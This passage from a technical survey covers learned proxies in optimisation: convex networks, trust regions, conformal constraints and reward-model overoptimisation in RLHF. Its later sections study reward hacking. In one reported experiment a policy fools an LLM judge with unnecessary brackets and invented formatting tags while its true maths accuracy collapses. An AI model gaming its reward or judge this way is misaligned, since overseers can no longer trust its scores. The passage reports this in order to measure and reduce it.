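The top places could change just as easily. The two papers' scores for RaM differ by up to 0.02, perhaps because they used different versions of its loss. With the scores from Lyu and colleagues, RaM and UGTL would tie at an average rank of 3.1. DAR's first place depends on its settings, which had the best average rank of those Lyu and colleagues tried on these same tasks. With a margin of 0.3 instead of 0.4 in the loss, DAR's average rank would be 2.7 and RaM would lead with 2.2.

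One task can dominate an average score. CMA-ES has the highest average of all 25 methods, 0.897, because it scored 1.712 ± 0.754 on Ant, although it ranks 23rd on D'Kitty. Both papers also rank methods only by the best of 128 designs, so their rankings don't reflect the improvement in typical designs that COMs achieved.

### Is pessimism a kind of smoothing?

The penalty in COMs is to some extent a smoothness penalty. It is the average rise in the prediction between the start and the end of a search. Where the proxy's slope has size s, a small gradient ascent step with step size η moves the design by ηs and raises the prediction by about ηs². With a slope of 3 and a step size of 0.1, the prediction rises by about 0.9. For a single short step, penalising the rise is therefore nearly the same as penalising the squared slope at the recorded designs, which is a form of input smoothing.

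Over 50 steps, COMs differs from a general slope penalty because it penalises only the climbs that a search would make. A general slope penalty flattens the proxy in every direction, including the downward slopes away from the data. The proxy needs those downward slopes to be pessimistic. Suppose a recorded design scores 10 and the true score falls by 3 per unit of distance, so that it is 4 two units away. A proxy that fits the recorded design but can change by at most 1 per unit must predict at least 8 there, which overrates the distant design by at least 4. The proof for COMs accordingly assumes that the proxy can be considerably steeper than the true objective.

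Trabucco and colleagues likewise expect that smoothing may fail as a defence when the true function is itself rough.

The methods overlap in practice too. RoMA's shrinking steps are a form of caution. IOM flattens the proxy towards the average far from the data, and its guarantee assumes a limit on the slope. Adding pessimism to IOM did not improve it, which suggests that the two remedies correct many of the same errors.

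However, neither lowering predictions far from the data nor penalising steep slopes seems to be necessary. On Ant, the task where plain gradient ascent fails worst, RaM scores 0.920 and MATCH-OPT 0.933 without explicitly doing either. Lyu and colleagues still see a role for smoothness in the search, because gradient ascent can fail on an uneven or unstable proxy even when the proxy ranks the designs correctly.

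## Experiments with convex models and learned constraints

A convex proxy has no suboptimal local minima where a search could get stuck, but its global minimum may still be a poor solution. Comparisons of convex and ordinary models should therefore report prediction error, solving time and the true cost of the chosen solution separately. Few experiments report all three. From here on, f is again a cost, except in problems where the goal is a high reward.

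### How to make a network convex

Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, showed that a small change makes an ordinary neural network convex in its input x. Each layer computes

z_{k+1} = g(W_k z_k + S_k x + b_k),

where z_k is the output of the previous layer and g is an activation function such as ReLU. The first layer has no z_k and works on x alone. The final output is convex in x if no entry of W_k is negative and g is convex and never decreases.

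1. The first layer applies g to a linear function of x, which gives a convex function whatever the signs of the weights.
2. The next layer adds up convex functions with nonnegative weights, and then adds the linear term S_k x. The sum is still convex.
3. Applying a convex function that never decreases keeps it convex, and the same argument works for every later layer.

In practice, the developer resets any negative entry of W_k to zero after each training step. The entries of S_k can have either sign. An ordinary network can pass x through a layer unchanged by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), but W_k no longer allows the subtraction, so the direct connections S_k supply x to the layer instead.

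A small example shows what the restriction costs. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is allowed because the minus sign is in the first layer. Now suppose the costs at x = −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 1 and 0. An ordinary network can fit them exactly with

ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1),

but the −2 is forbidden in a convex network. The convex function with the smallest squared error predicts one third at all three points, so it can't distinguish the bad solution in the middle from the two good ones. Extra neurons do not help.

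Convexity is less restrictive when the variables are zeros and ones. No assignment is an average of other assignments, so a convex function can match any set of costs across all of them, as an entry-wise affine function can. However, the convex function's minimum may be at a fractional solution, and rounding that solution can raise the predicted cost.

Amos and colleagues also describe a partially convex network, which is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the others. A circuit proxy of this type could be convex in the assignment X with no restriction on how it depends on the circuit C.

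### Faster solving, unknown true cost

To find the exact optimum of an ordinary ReLU network, a solver has to determine whether each neuron is on or off, and the number of combinations doubles with each neuron. With a convex network, the solver can replace each equation z = max(0, a) with two inequalities, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. Minimising the output pushes every z down to the larger of 0 and a, so the solver gets the exact answer without any on/off choices.

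This shortcut fails if the problem favours a high output, because the solver can then raise z above its correct value, making the prediction meaningless. A convex network therefore suits a quantity to be minimised or kept below a limit. If the quantity is to be maximised or kept above a limit, the network should be concave, which a developer can get by training a convex network on the negated values.

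*Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira, 2026) compares convex and ordinary networks of equal size on three problems. The first, taken from *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (Maragno, Wiberg and colleagues, 2021), is to find the cheapest food-aid basket that is nutritious and palatable, with a network predicting palatability from the amounts of 25 foods. The second is to route the wells in an oil field to collect as much oil as possible, with networks predicting pressures and flows. The third is to blend wines at the lowest cost while keeping their predicted quality above a limit.

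The table shows one case from each problem. Both networks use the same commercial solver and the on-or-off formulation. The food-aid networks have two layers of 50 neurons, the oil field has eight wells, and the wine producer makes five blends.

| | Food aid | Oil field | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error, convex | 0.00097 | 0.00166 | 0.445 |
| Squared prediction error, ordinary | 0.00079 | 0.00018 | 0.434 |
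| Solving time, convex | 0.03 s | 34 s | 204 s |
| Solving time, ordinary | 54 s | 352 s | 26 s |
| Value of the solution, convex | cost 32,044 | oil 1.215 | cost 6.51 |
| Value of the solution, ordinary | cost 32,210 | oil 1.288 | cost 6.39 |

The oil-field errors are from the network for the risers, the pipes that carry the oil up to the separators. It was the only one of the nine oil-field networks that convexity clearly made less accurate.

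On the food aid problem, the convex network was much faster to optimise than the ordinary one, and the gain grew with network size. With two layers of 100 neurons, the solver took 0.05 seconds on the convex version and had not finished with the ordinary one after an hour. On the largest wine problem, however, the convex network was slower. The fitted quality function was convex, but the problem set a lower limit on quality, and convexity does not make that kind of constraint easier to solve.

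We cannot tell from the last two rows which network led to better decisions. Food prices are known, so the convex network's basket is indeed half a per cent cheaper, but this may be only because the network overestimates its palatability. In the oil field, the ordinary network predicted 6 per cent more oil. It was more accurate on held-out data, so the extra oil could be real, or the solver could have found a point where the network overestimates production. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira attribute such differences to the fitted networks and do not check the solutions against the true functions. Their results therefore support using convexity to solve problems faster, but do not establish how it affects the exploitation gap.

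### Convex models in control

Amos and colleagues measured true rewards in ten simulated control tasks. Their network estimated how much future reward each action would bring, and the estimate was concave in the action, so a solver could search for the action with the highest estimate at every step. For comparison, they ran DDPG, a standard method that places no restriction on the shape of the proxy and trains a second network, a learned optimiser, to choose actions with high estimates.

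The concave proxy reached a higher reward on six tasks, reached a lower one on three and tied on one. Some differences were large. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the concave proxy scored 3,823 against 2,910, but on Walker2d it scored 298 against 1,604. One possible reason for the failures is that in some states the best action is at one of two opposite extremes and an action in between is poor, which a concave reward can't represent. The figures are each method's highest test reward, which hides unstable results, and the methods also search differently. Both methods kept collecting new experience during training, so they could correct a proxy that overrated an action. Offline optimisation doesn't allow this correction.

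Another of their experiments separates the effect of the model's shape from that of the search method. The task was to fill in the missing half of a photograph of a face by finding the half with the lowest score. With gradient descent, the convex network had a squared error of 872. Removing the convexity restriction lowered the error to 851, while keeping the restriction and switching to a solver designed for convex functions lowered it to 833.

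Controllers that plan several steps ahead need a stronger restriction, because the prediction for one step becomes an input to the next, and a convex function of a convex function need not be convex. For example, |x| − 1 has a single valley, but applying it twice gives ||x| − 1| − 1, which has valleys at x = −1 and x = 1. *Real-Time Machine-Learning-Based Optimization Using Input Convex Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2023) notes that predictions over several steps stay convex if the weights on the inputs are nonnegative too. The prediction then cannot fall when an input rises. In a model of a building's temperature, the developer would have to enter cooling power with its sign reversed, because cooling lowers the temperature.

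### Several convex pieces

A nonconvex proxy can keep some of the speed of convex optimisation. Wang, Patrinos and Bemporad, in *Parametric Nonconvex Optimization via Convex Surrogates*, build one from K pieces, each a convex function passed through an increasing one. The proxy's value is the lowest of the pieces' values at each point. Since the increasing function does not move a piece's lowest point, a solver can minimise the K convex functions separately and keep the best result.

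They tested this on the six-hump camel function, a standard two-variable test function with several valleys, the two deepest of which are equally deep. They fitted the proxy to 1,000 random points. With two pieces it captured the region containing both of the deepest valleys, and with five it resembled the whole function. The lowest point of the five-piece proxy was (0.092, −0.724), where the true cost is −1.0306, only 0.001 above the true minimum of −1.0316. An ordinary search on the true function ended in one of the shallower valleys from 36 of 100 random starts.

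This is a favourable case because 1,000 points cover two variables densely, so the optimiser cannot move far from the data. The experiment also did not include an unrestricted network for comparison.

In the paper's other experiment, a robot followed a curved track and had to plan its next moves every tenth of a second. The proxy supplied a first guess, which a solver then improved using the true objective. The table gives the total time per plan in milliseconds.

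| Starting point for the solver | Average | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.1 | 15.6 |
| Previous plan, moved on by one step | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Convex proxy's solution | 2.7 | 5.5 |

Using the proxy was no faster on average than reusing the previous plan, though its worst case was better. An error in the proxy slows the solver but hardly affects the final plan, because the solver refines the proxy's solution against the true objective. This method needs a true objective that takes milliseconds to evaluate, whereas in circuit design an evaluation takes hours.

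### Smoothing the training problem

In some methods, "smooth" describes a change to how a learned optimiser is trained, not a change to the proxy. In these methods, a model predicts the numbers that a conventional solver needs to make a decision. Schiffer, Hoppe and colleagues (2026), in *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning*, explain why accurate predictions are the wrong goal for the model. If it predicts customer demand 5 per cent too low, a delivery company may have to send a second truck, whereas a prediction 5 per cent too high only leaves some empty space in the first. Training should therefore minimise the cost of the final decision.

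This cost is difficult to minimise with gradient descent because it changes in jumps. Suppose a solver picks route A, which costs 10, when the model's output θ is positive, and route B, which costs 20, when θ is negative. A small change in θ nearly always leaves the route and its cost unchanged. The slope is therefore zero at nearly every value of θ, so gradient descent can't use it to improve θ.

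One solution is to add random noise to θ and minimise the average cost. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, the average cost is 16.9 at θ = −0.5 and 13.1 at θ = 0.5, and it falls steadily in between. Gradient descent can now move θ towards the cheaper route. *Generalization Bounds of Surrogate Policies for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* analyses policies of this kind. The paper proves that, under a condition on how the model's outputs are distributed, the excess cost on new problems is at most of order

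λ + 1/(λ√n),

plus terms for imperfect training and for the limits of the model. Here λ is the amount of noise and n is the number of training problems. More noise makes the average cost differ more from the cost without noise, which is the first term, but it also makes the result depend less on which problems happened to be in the training set. The sum is smallest when λ is about n^(−1/4), and it then shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes 16 times as many problems.

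*Landscape Surrogate* (Zharmagambetov, Amos and colleagues, 2023) smooths the training problem with a learned model instead of noise. Its method, LANCER, trains a network M to predict the true cost of the final decision directly from the numbers given to the solver. LANCER alternates between two steps.

1. It runs the solver on the current model's outputs, measures the true cost of each decision, and fits M to these costs and those from earlier rounds.
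2. It changes the model so that M predicts lower costs, usually with only 10 or 20 small updates, and then returns to the first step.

The model could exploit errors in M, which is a learned proxy. But each new round measures the true cost of the model's latest decisions, which corrects M where it is too optimistic before the model can go far. Zharmagambetov and colleagues report costs that match or beat those of earlier methods, with fewer solver runs. They have no proof that the procedure converges. They also reuse a finished M on new problems without running the solver again, which saves time but removes this protection.

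Both methods use true costs throughout training, so neither tests whether a smooth proxy is harder to exploit. Adding noise does not correct a wrong proxy. If a proxy puts the cost of route B at 5 instead of 20, the average predicted cost falls as θ falls, however much noise is added, and training leads smoothly to the worse route.

### Why solutions end up on a learned boundary

The cheapest food-aid baskets tend to lie at the learned limit, just as the best circuits tend to use every DSP that the learned constraint allows. Palatable food tends to cost more, so the cheapest basket with a predicted palatability of at least 0.5 will usually have a predicted palatability of exactly 0.5.

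Even if the proxy is as likely to be too high as too low at that limit, half of the solutions will violate the true constraint. The real proportion can be higher, because the solver selects baskets that are cheap for their predicted palatability, and some of those predictions are too high.

A safety margin helps only if the designer knows how large the errors are at the solutions the solver returns. Maragno and colleagues could measure these errors because a simulator gave the true palatability of any basket, on a scale from 0 to 1. They trained several kinds of model on data from 121,589 baskets and solved the food-aid problem for 100 different sets of prices. The table gives the average squared error of the predictions.

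| | Held-out baskets | Solver's baskets | Solver's baskets inside the trust region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.042 |
| Decision tree | 0.014 | 0.273 | 0.059 |
| Random forest | 0.018 | 0.252 | 0.025 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.006 | 0.250 | 0.017 |
| Neural network | 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.001 |

Without the trust region, the models' errors were far higher on the solver's baskets than on held-out data, 55 times as high for the neural network. The boosted trees had a squared error of 0.25, which means a typical error of 0.5, or half the scale.

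The neural network's typical error was about 0.03 on held-out baskets. If errors at the boundary were of this size and normally distributed around zero, requiring a prediction of 0.55 instead of 0.5 would cut violations from 50 to about 6 per cent. On the baskets the solver chose, the typical error was 0.23, and the same margin would leave violations at 42 per cent.

The table also provides some evidence about smoothness. A linear regression is both convex and concave, and it is as smooth as a function can be because its slope never changes. A decision tree is a set of flat steps with jumps between them. Their errors at the solver's baskets were nearly the same, 0.256 and 0.273, and the trust region cut both by about four fifths. The two models also differ in accuracy, so this is not a controlled test of smoothness, but distance from the data mattered much more than smoothness on this problem.

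### Staying inside the convex hull

The trust region is the convex hull of the recorded baskets, meaning all the baskets that one can make by mixing recorded ones. In symbols, a solution x must satisfy

x = Σ λ_i x_i, with every λ_i ≥ 0 and Σ λ_i = 1,

where x_i are the recorded solutions and λ_i is the share of each in the mixture. These conditions are linear, so a solver can handle them easily, though each recorded solution adds a variable. For the boosted trees, the average solving time rose from half a second to a minute.

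If true palatability is concave, a mixture of baskets is at least as palatable as the weighted average of those baskets, so mixing baskets that all score 0.5 or more must give a score of at least 0.5, whatever the proxy predicts. A designer could therefore search only the hull of baskets known to be palatable and do without a learned constraint. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira found that palatability was approximately concave in their version of the data. The guarantee depends on the shape of the true function, so fitting a concave proxy to a function that is not concave would not provide it.

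The hull rules out good solutions along with bad ones. In the earlier example, the data ran from x = 0 to x = 1 and a straight-line proxy led the search to x = 3. The hull would have stopped the search at x = 1, the true optimum. If the true cost had kept falling beyond x = 1, the hull would have kept the search from reaching the better solutions there.

The restriction is extreme for choices between zero and one. No assignment is an average of others, so the hull of the recorded circuit assignments contains no new ones, and a designer would be left with the 200 already synthesised. Maragno and colleagues encountered the same effect in their second case, which designed chemotherapy regimens using data from 495 groups of patients in past clinical trials. Their trust region allows new doses, but only combinations of drugs that an earlier trial had already used. They considered this an advantage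 because it excludes treatments no doctor would find reasonable.

Maragno and colleagues also tried a looser version, which accepts solutions within a distance ε of the hull. Costs fell as ε grew, and the true palatability stayed near the required 0.5 as long as ε was below about 0.25, so the proxy was still usable slightly outside the data. But finding that distance required the simulator, and a designer with only a fixed dataset would have to guess it.

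The hull can also include regions without any data. If the recorded solutions lie near −1 and near 1, the point 0 is inside the hull but has no data near it. In the earlier example with costs of 0, 1 and 0, that is the worst point. Maragno and colleagues therefore sort the data into clusters and require the solution to lie inside the hull of one of them. With 50 clusters in the food-aid problem, the cost rose by less than 0.25 per cent on average. The solver could work on the clusters in parallel, which cut the solving time by 89 per cent.

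### Requiring several models to agree

Another remedy is to train many models on random samples of the data and require most of them to accept the solution. Maragno and colleagues tried this with 25 decision trees, each fitted to a random half of 1,000 baskets. Requiring every tree to accept the basket, rather than at least half of them, raised the true palatability by 11.3 per cent and the cost by 2.5 per cent. It also made violations rarer and smaller.

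Predicted palatability rose by 20.8 per cent, nearly twice as much as true palatability. Part of the apparent safety therefore reflected an error that the trees shared, as we would expect from similar models trained on overlapping data. Ovalle and colleagues point out that the method has no formal guarantee and that each added model enlarges the optimisation problem.

The alternative that Ovalle and colleagues tested on their reactor problem uses conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin. The method trains one model, ĥ, to predict the constrained quantity and another, û, to predict the size of ĥ's error. It then divides the size of each actual error on held-out data by the predicted size. With 99 held-out points and a target of 90 per cent, it takes the 90th smallest ratio, q, and requires the whole interval from ĥ − qû to ĥ + qû to lie within the limits.

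For instance, if a reactor must deliver a flow of at least 50, the predicted error is 2 and q is 1.8, the solver must find a design with a predicted flow of at least 53.6. The margin grows where û predicts larger errors, so the method applies a form of pessimism to the constraint. Ovalle and colleagues report that their method consistently reached its feasibility targets and was much faster than large ensembles because it needs only two models.

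Their theorem guarantees that an accepted solution is truly feasible with at least the target probability. It assumes that, given whether a design is truly feasible, the method's decision to accept it is independent of whether the interval contains the true value. This is hard to defend for infeasible designs because, if measurements are exact, the method can accept one only when its interval misses the true value.

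Suppose 100 of 1,000 random designs are feasible, and the intervals are right for 90 per cent of both the feasible and the infeasible designs. Then 90 of the 900 infeasible designs have wrong intervals. If half of those intervals are optimistic enough for the design to pass, the method accepts 45 infeasible designs. If it also accepts 60 feasible designs, 43 per cent of the accepted designs violate the constraint, even though 90 per cent of the intervals are right.

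The optimiser then picks the best-scoring design among those accepted, which may not resemble a random one. If breaking the constraint saves money, the infeasible designs will tend to be among the cheapest. The good results on the reactor are therefore evidence about that problem but do not confirm the guarantee in general. If the designer can evaluate the true constraint at some points, it is more reliable to measure it at the proposed solution, refit the model nearby and search again. Ovalle and colleagues describe existing methods that do this and also restrict each new search to a region where the model is accurate, but these methods need direct access to the true constraint and typically assume noise-free data.

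## Experiments with reward models and language models

Few of the engineering experiments report both the proxy's prediction for the chosen solution and that solution's true value. Language model researchers often measure both, because they can use a second, larger model as the true objective. In this section, f is a reward, the solutions are answers to prompts, and the learned optimiser is a language model, called the "policy" in the literature.

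### From preferences to a trained model

People find it hard to score an answer but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people to choose, and fit a reward model f̂ that gives each answer a number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability

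σ(f̂(a) − f̂(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 per cent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. Training minimises the average of −ln σ(f̂(winner) − f̂(loser)), the Bradley–Terry loss, over the training pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

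In the next step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. To limit exploitation, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π₀. The policy π then maximises

average of f̂ − λ × KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the answers that the policy gives, measured in nats. If the policy always gives an answer that the starting model gave 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many other such restraints have appeared in research papers, but the next generation of models did not use them.

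Best-of-n is a simpler optimiser that needs no training. It samples n answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Its drift is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which defined the true objective. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

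The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the starting model scores 0, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how fast exploitation reduces it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, where n is about 1,400. At d = 5 the score has fallen back to 0. Halving β would double the highest attainable score, but reaching it would take about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

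Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to proxy errors that grow as the policy leaves the training data. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall, because in the simple cases they analyse, choosing answers partly for their noise, as in the optimiser's curse, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. As an example of the growing errors, longer answers may be better throughout the preference data, so the reward model learns to favour length and still does after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues saw policies write overlong answers in other experiments. A smoother reward model would not obviously prevent this, because a score that climbs steadily with length is already smooth.

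Larger reward models led to higher gold scores. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of α fitted every size, so the whole improvement came from a smaller β. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

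Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to best-of-n, regardless of their size or the amount of training data. Test error may be a reasonable guide to the exploitation gap among proxies of one family trained with the same method, though a low test error doesn't guarantee a small gap, as the table of five assignments showed.

In a comparison of only two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

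The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given drift, so it only had the same effect as stopping training early. It also widened the exploitation gap, because the proxy's score at the same drift was higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Their experiments also leave out the difference between what human raters choose and what they want, because they treat the gold model's score as the true objective.

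### How much preference data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift in nats. They derive this from a model in which the true rewards of all answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p.

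1. A policy that drifts by at most K can gain at most s√(2K), however much it knows about the rewards.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The best of the relevant ones is on average at most s√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

The gain can't exceed the smaller of the two limits, and Aouad and colleagues construct a procedure that comes within a constant factor of that limit. Under these assumptions, letting the policy drift by much more than ln(pM) nats brings no further gain and risks exploitation.

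They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, each fitted to M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in this peak, ln M 99.0 per cent, √M 80.3 per cent and M 57.1 per cent. The first two fits were too close to distinguish, but √ln M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The pattern held when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √ln M by only 40 per cent.

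The derivation assumes no smoothness, so knowing the reward of one answer doesn't help predict the reward of a similar one. In the experiment, every test answer was new, so the reward models must have generalised from answers they had seen. The formula fits well, but for the derivation to apply, its "answers" would have to stand for kinds of answer that recur across prompts.

### When the drift penalty fails

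Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error and ask whether a KL penalty is enough to control the error. Whether it is enough depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare among the starting model's answers. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

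Suppose the policy copies the starting model 99 per cent of the time and otherwise gives answers with errors above 1,000. These rare answers add at least 10 to the average proxy reward. They would add the same amount if they were a thousand times rarer and their errors were a thousand times larger. The table gives the policy's drift from the starting model in nats.

| Probability of an error above t | 1 per cent of answers, error above 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 answers, error above 1,000,000 |
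|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, 1/t³ | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| Light tail, e^(−t) | 9.9 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, a gain of 10 in the proxy reward always requires about 10 nats of drift from the starting model. With the heavy tail, the required drift goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that this holds for every heavy-tailed reward. The policy can then reach any proxy reward with almost no drift, and if the true reward has a light tail, the policy's true reward stays close to the starting model's. They also prove that if the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true reward grow without limit.

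To find out which case applies, they scored 16,000 answers by a chat model with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were approximately normally distributed, so their tail is light. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Outputting the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so rare extreme answers are a poor way to exploit this reward model.

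Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed, and that the error is probably not independent of the true reward. The two would be dependent, for example, if a reward model kept favouring longer responses after extra length had stopped helping.

Smoothness could help here because, under the high-dimensional distributions that Bubeck and Sellke consider, limiting the slope of the error would give the error a light tail. That would rule out the catastrophic case, but not ordinary exploitation of the proxy.

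### Steering the policy towards flat optima

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, leave the reward model as it is and change how the policy trains on it. They maximise

average of f̂ − γ × (size of the gradient)²,

where the gradient is the slope of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights. At an exact maximum the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak. But a short distance away it is large around a sharp peak and small around a flat one, so the penalty pushes training towards flat peaks.

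Their case for flat peaks rests on two propositions, which assume that answers are points in a continuous space, that the policy's answers are normally distributed around a mean, and that the proxy's slope changes at a rate of at most κ. A pair of answers counts as too sharp if they are within distance δ of each other but their proxy scores differ by more than h.

The first proposition says that a flat optimum has few such pairs. Suppose that small changes in the weights, up to some fixed size, lower the average proxy reward by at most ℓ, and that these changes can move the mean answer a distance D in any direction. The proxy's slope at the mean answer is then at most

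G = ℓ/D + κD/2 + κz,

where z is the average distance of the policy's answers from their mean. Since the slope changes gradually, it stays moderate near the mean. A pair can be too sharp only if at least one of the answers is further from the mean than (h/δ − G)/κ.

As an example, suppose that answers vary along one dimension and that κ = 0.2, D = 0.5, z = 1, δ = 0.5 and h = 1. For a flat optimum with ℓ = 0.1, the distance is 7.75, and fewer than one pair in 100 million is too sharp. For a less flat optimum with ℓ = 0.5, the distance is 3.75, and at most about 0.6 per cent of pairs are too sharp.

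The second proposition says that pairs which are too sharp are errors. It assumes that the true reward has a Lipschitz constant L, so the true rewards of two answers within δ of each other differ by at most Lδ. If h is larger than that, the proxy must be exaggerating the difference. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own answers then exceeds the loss of the true reward by at least

2 × [σ(h) − σ(Lδ)]² × (share of pairs that are too sharp).

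With h = 1, Lδ = 0.2 and one pair in ten too sharp, the excess loss is at least 0.007. This bound is small compared with 0.69, the loss from giving every answer the same score.

Sharp pairs prove that the proxy is wrong, but a proxy without them can still be wrong. For example, a reward that rises gently with length has no sharp pairs. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong. In that case, the penalty could even cause exploitation, and a small gradient would be a misleading sign of safety. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

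The Lipschitz assumption is also hard to apply to text, because it needs a measure of distance between answers. In mathematics, changing one digit can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance by meaning, for example in the model's internal representation.

### Summaries, instructions and mathematics

Ackermann and colleagues first tested an indirect method, reference resets, on summaries of Reddit posts. This method keeps the KL penalty but replaces its reference model, initially the starting model, with the current policy every 200 steps. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to judge the summaries against reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, resets raised the win rate from 62.2 per cent with a fixed KL penalty to 78.1 per cent. Resets also raised the win rates of two of the other three policies, by 8 and 16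 percentage points, and made almost no difference to the last. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, had a win rate of 45.9 per cent with the same Pythia model.

After each reset, the gradient jumped and then shrank. As it shrank, so did the sharpness of the optimum and the reward model's loss on the policy's own answers. This fits the theory, but all three might also fall for another reason as training stabilises. Weakening the KL penalty, either at once or gradually, did not match the resets.

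In one summarisation run with a strong explicit gradient penalty, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell below its initial value, meaning that it scored these answers more accurately than the ones the policy began with. Neither resets nor the KL penalty achieved this.

To compute the explicit penalty, the method finds the gradient at the current weights, moves the weights a tiny step along it, finds the gradient again for the same answers, and uses the difference. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

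The main tests of the penalty used Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes. For AlpacaFarm, a collection of everyday instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results, which are given as win rates against reference answers. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results are percentages of correct answers. The training reward for GSM8K came either from a rule that checks the answer or from another language model acting as judge, plus points for correct formatting.

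| | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, 0.5 billion parameters | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| AlpacaFarm, 1.5 billion | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, 3 billion | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K with rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
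| GSM8K with judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The judge experiment shows exploitation most clearly. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored each answer from 1 to 5 with access to the correct solution. Without a penalty, its scores for the smaller policy rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. The policy had learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this began. The larger policy's accuracy ended at 1.9 per cent, far lower than before training.

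On MATH, a harder set of problems, the gradient penalty raised accuracy from 54.8 to 57.6 per cent. On the hardest fifth of the questions, accuracy without a penalty rose from 11.7 to 15.2 per cent and then fell to 14.3, but with the penalty it rose to 16.2. This is a weaker case of exploitation because a rule checked the answers.

Other results make the gradient penalty's advantage look smaller. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times for the middle-sized model. The gradient penalty won twice, but reference resets won 42.4 to 40.2 per cent in the run with the most accurate reward model. In the mathematics experiments, they did not tune the strength of either penalty, so the KL penalty might do better with other settings. In the appendix, the explicit penalty reached at most 58.4 per cent on the Reddit summaries with the 1-billion Pythia model, less than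 the 62.2 per cent for a tuned KL penalty. That figure comes from a single run.

The results are good evidence that flatness in the policy's weights can reduce exploitation. They do not test the 2022 conjecture, because the proxy had the same shape in every comparison.

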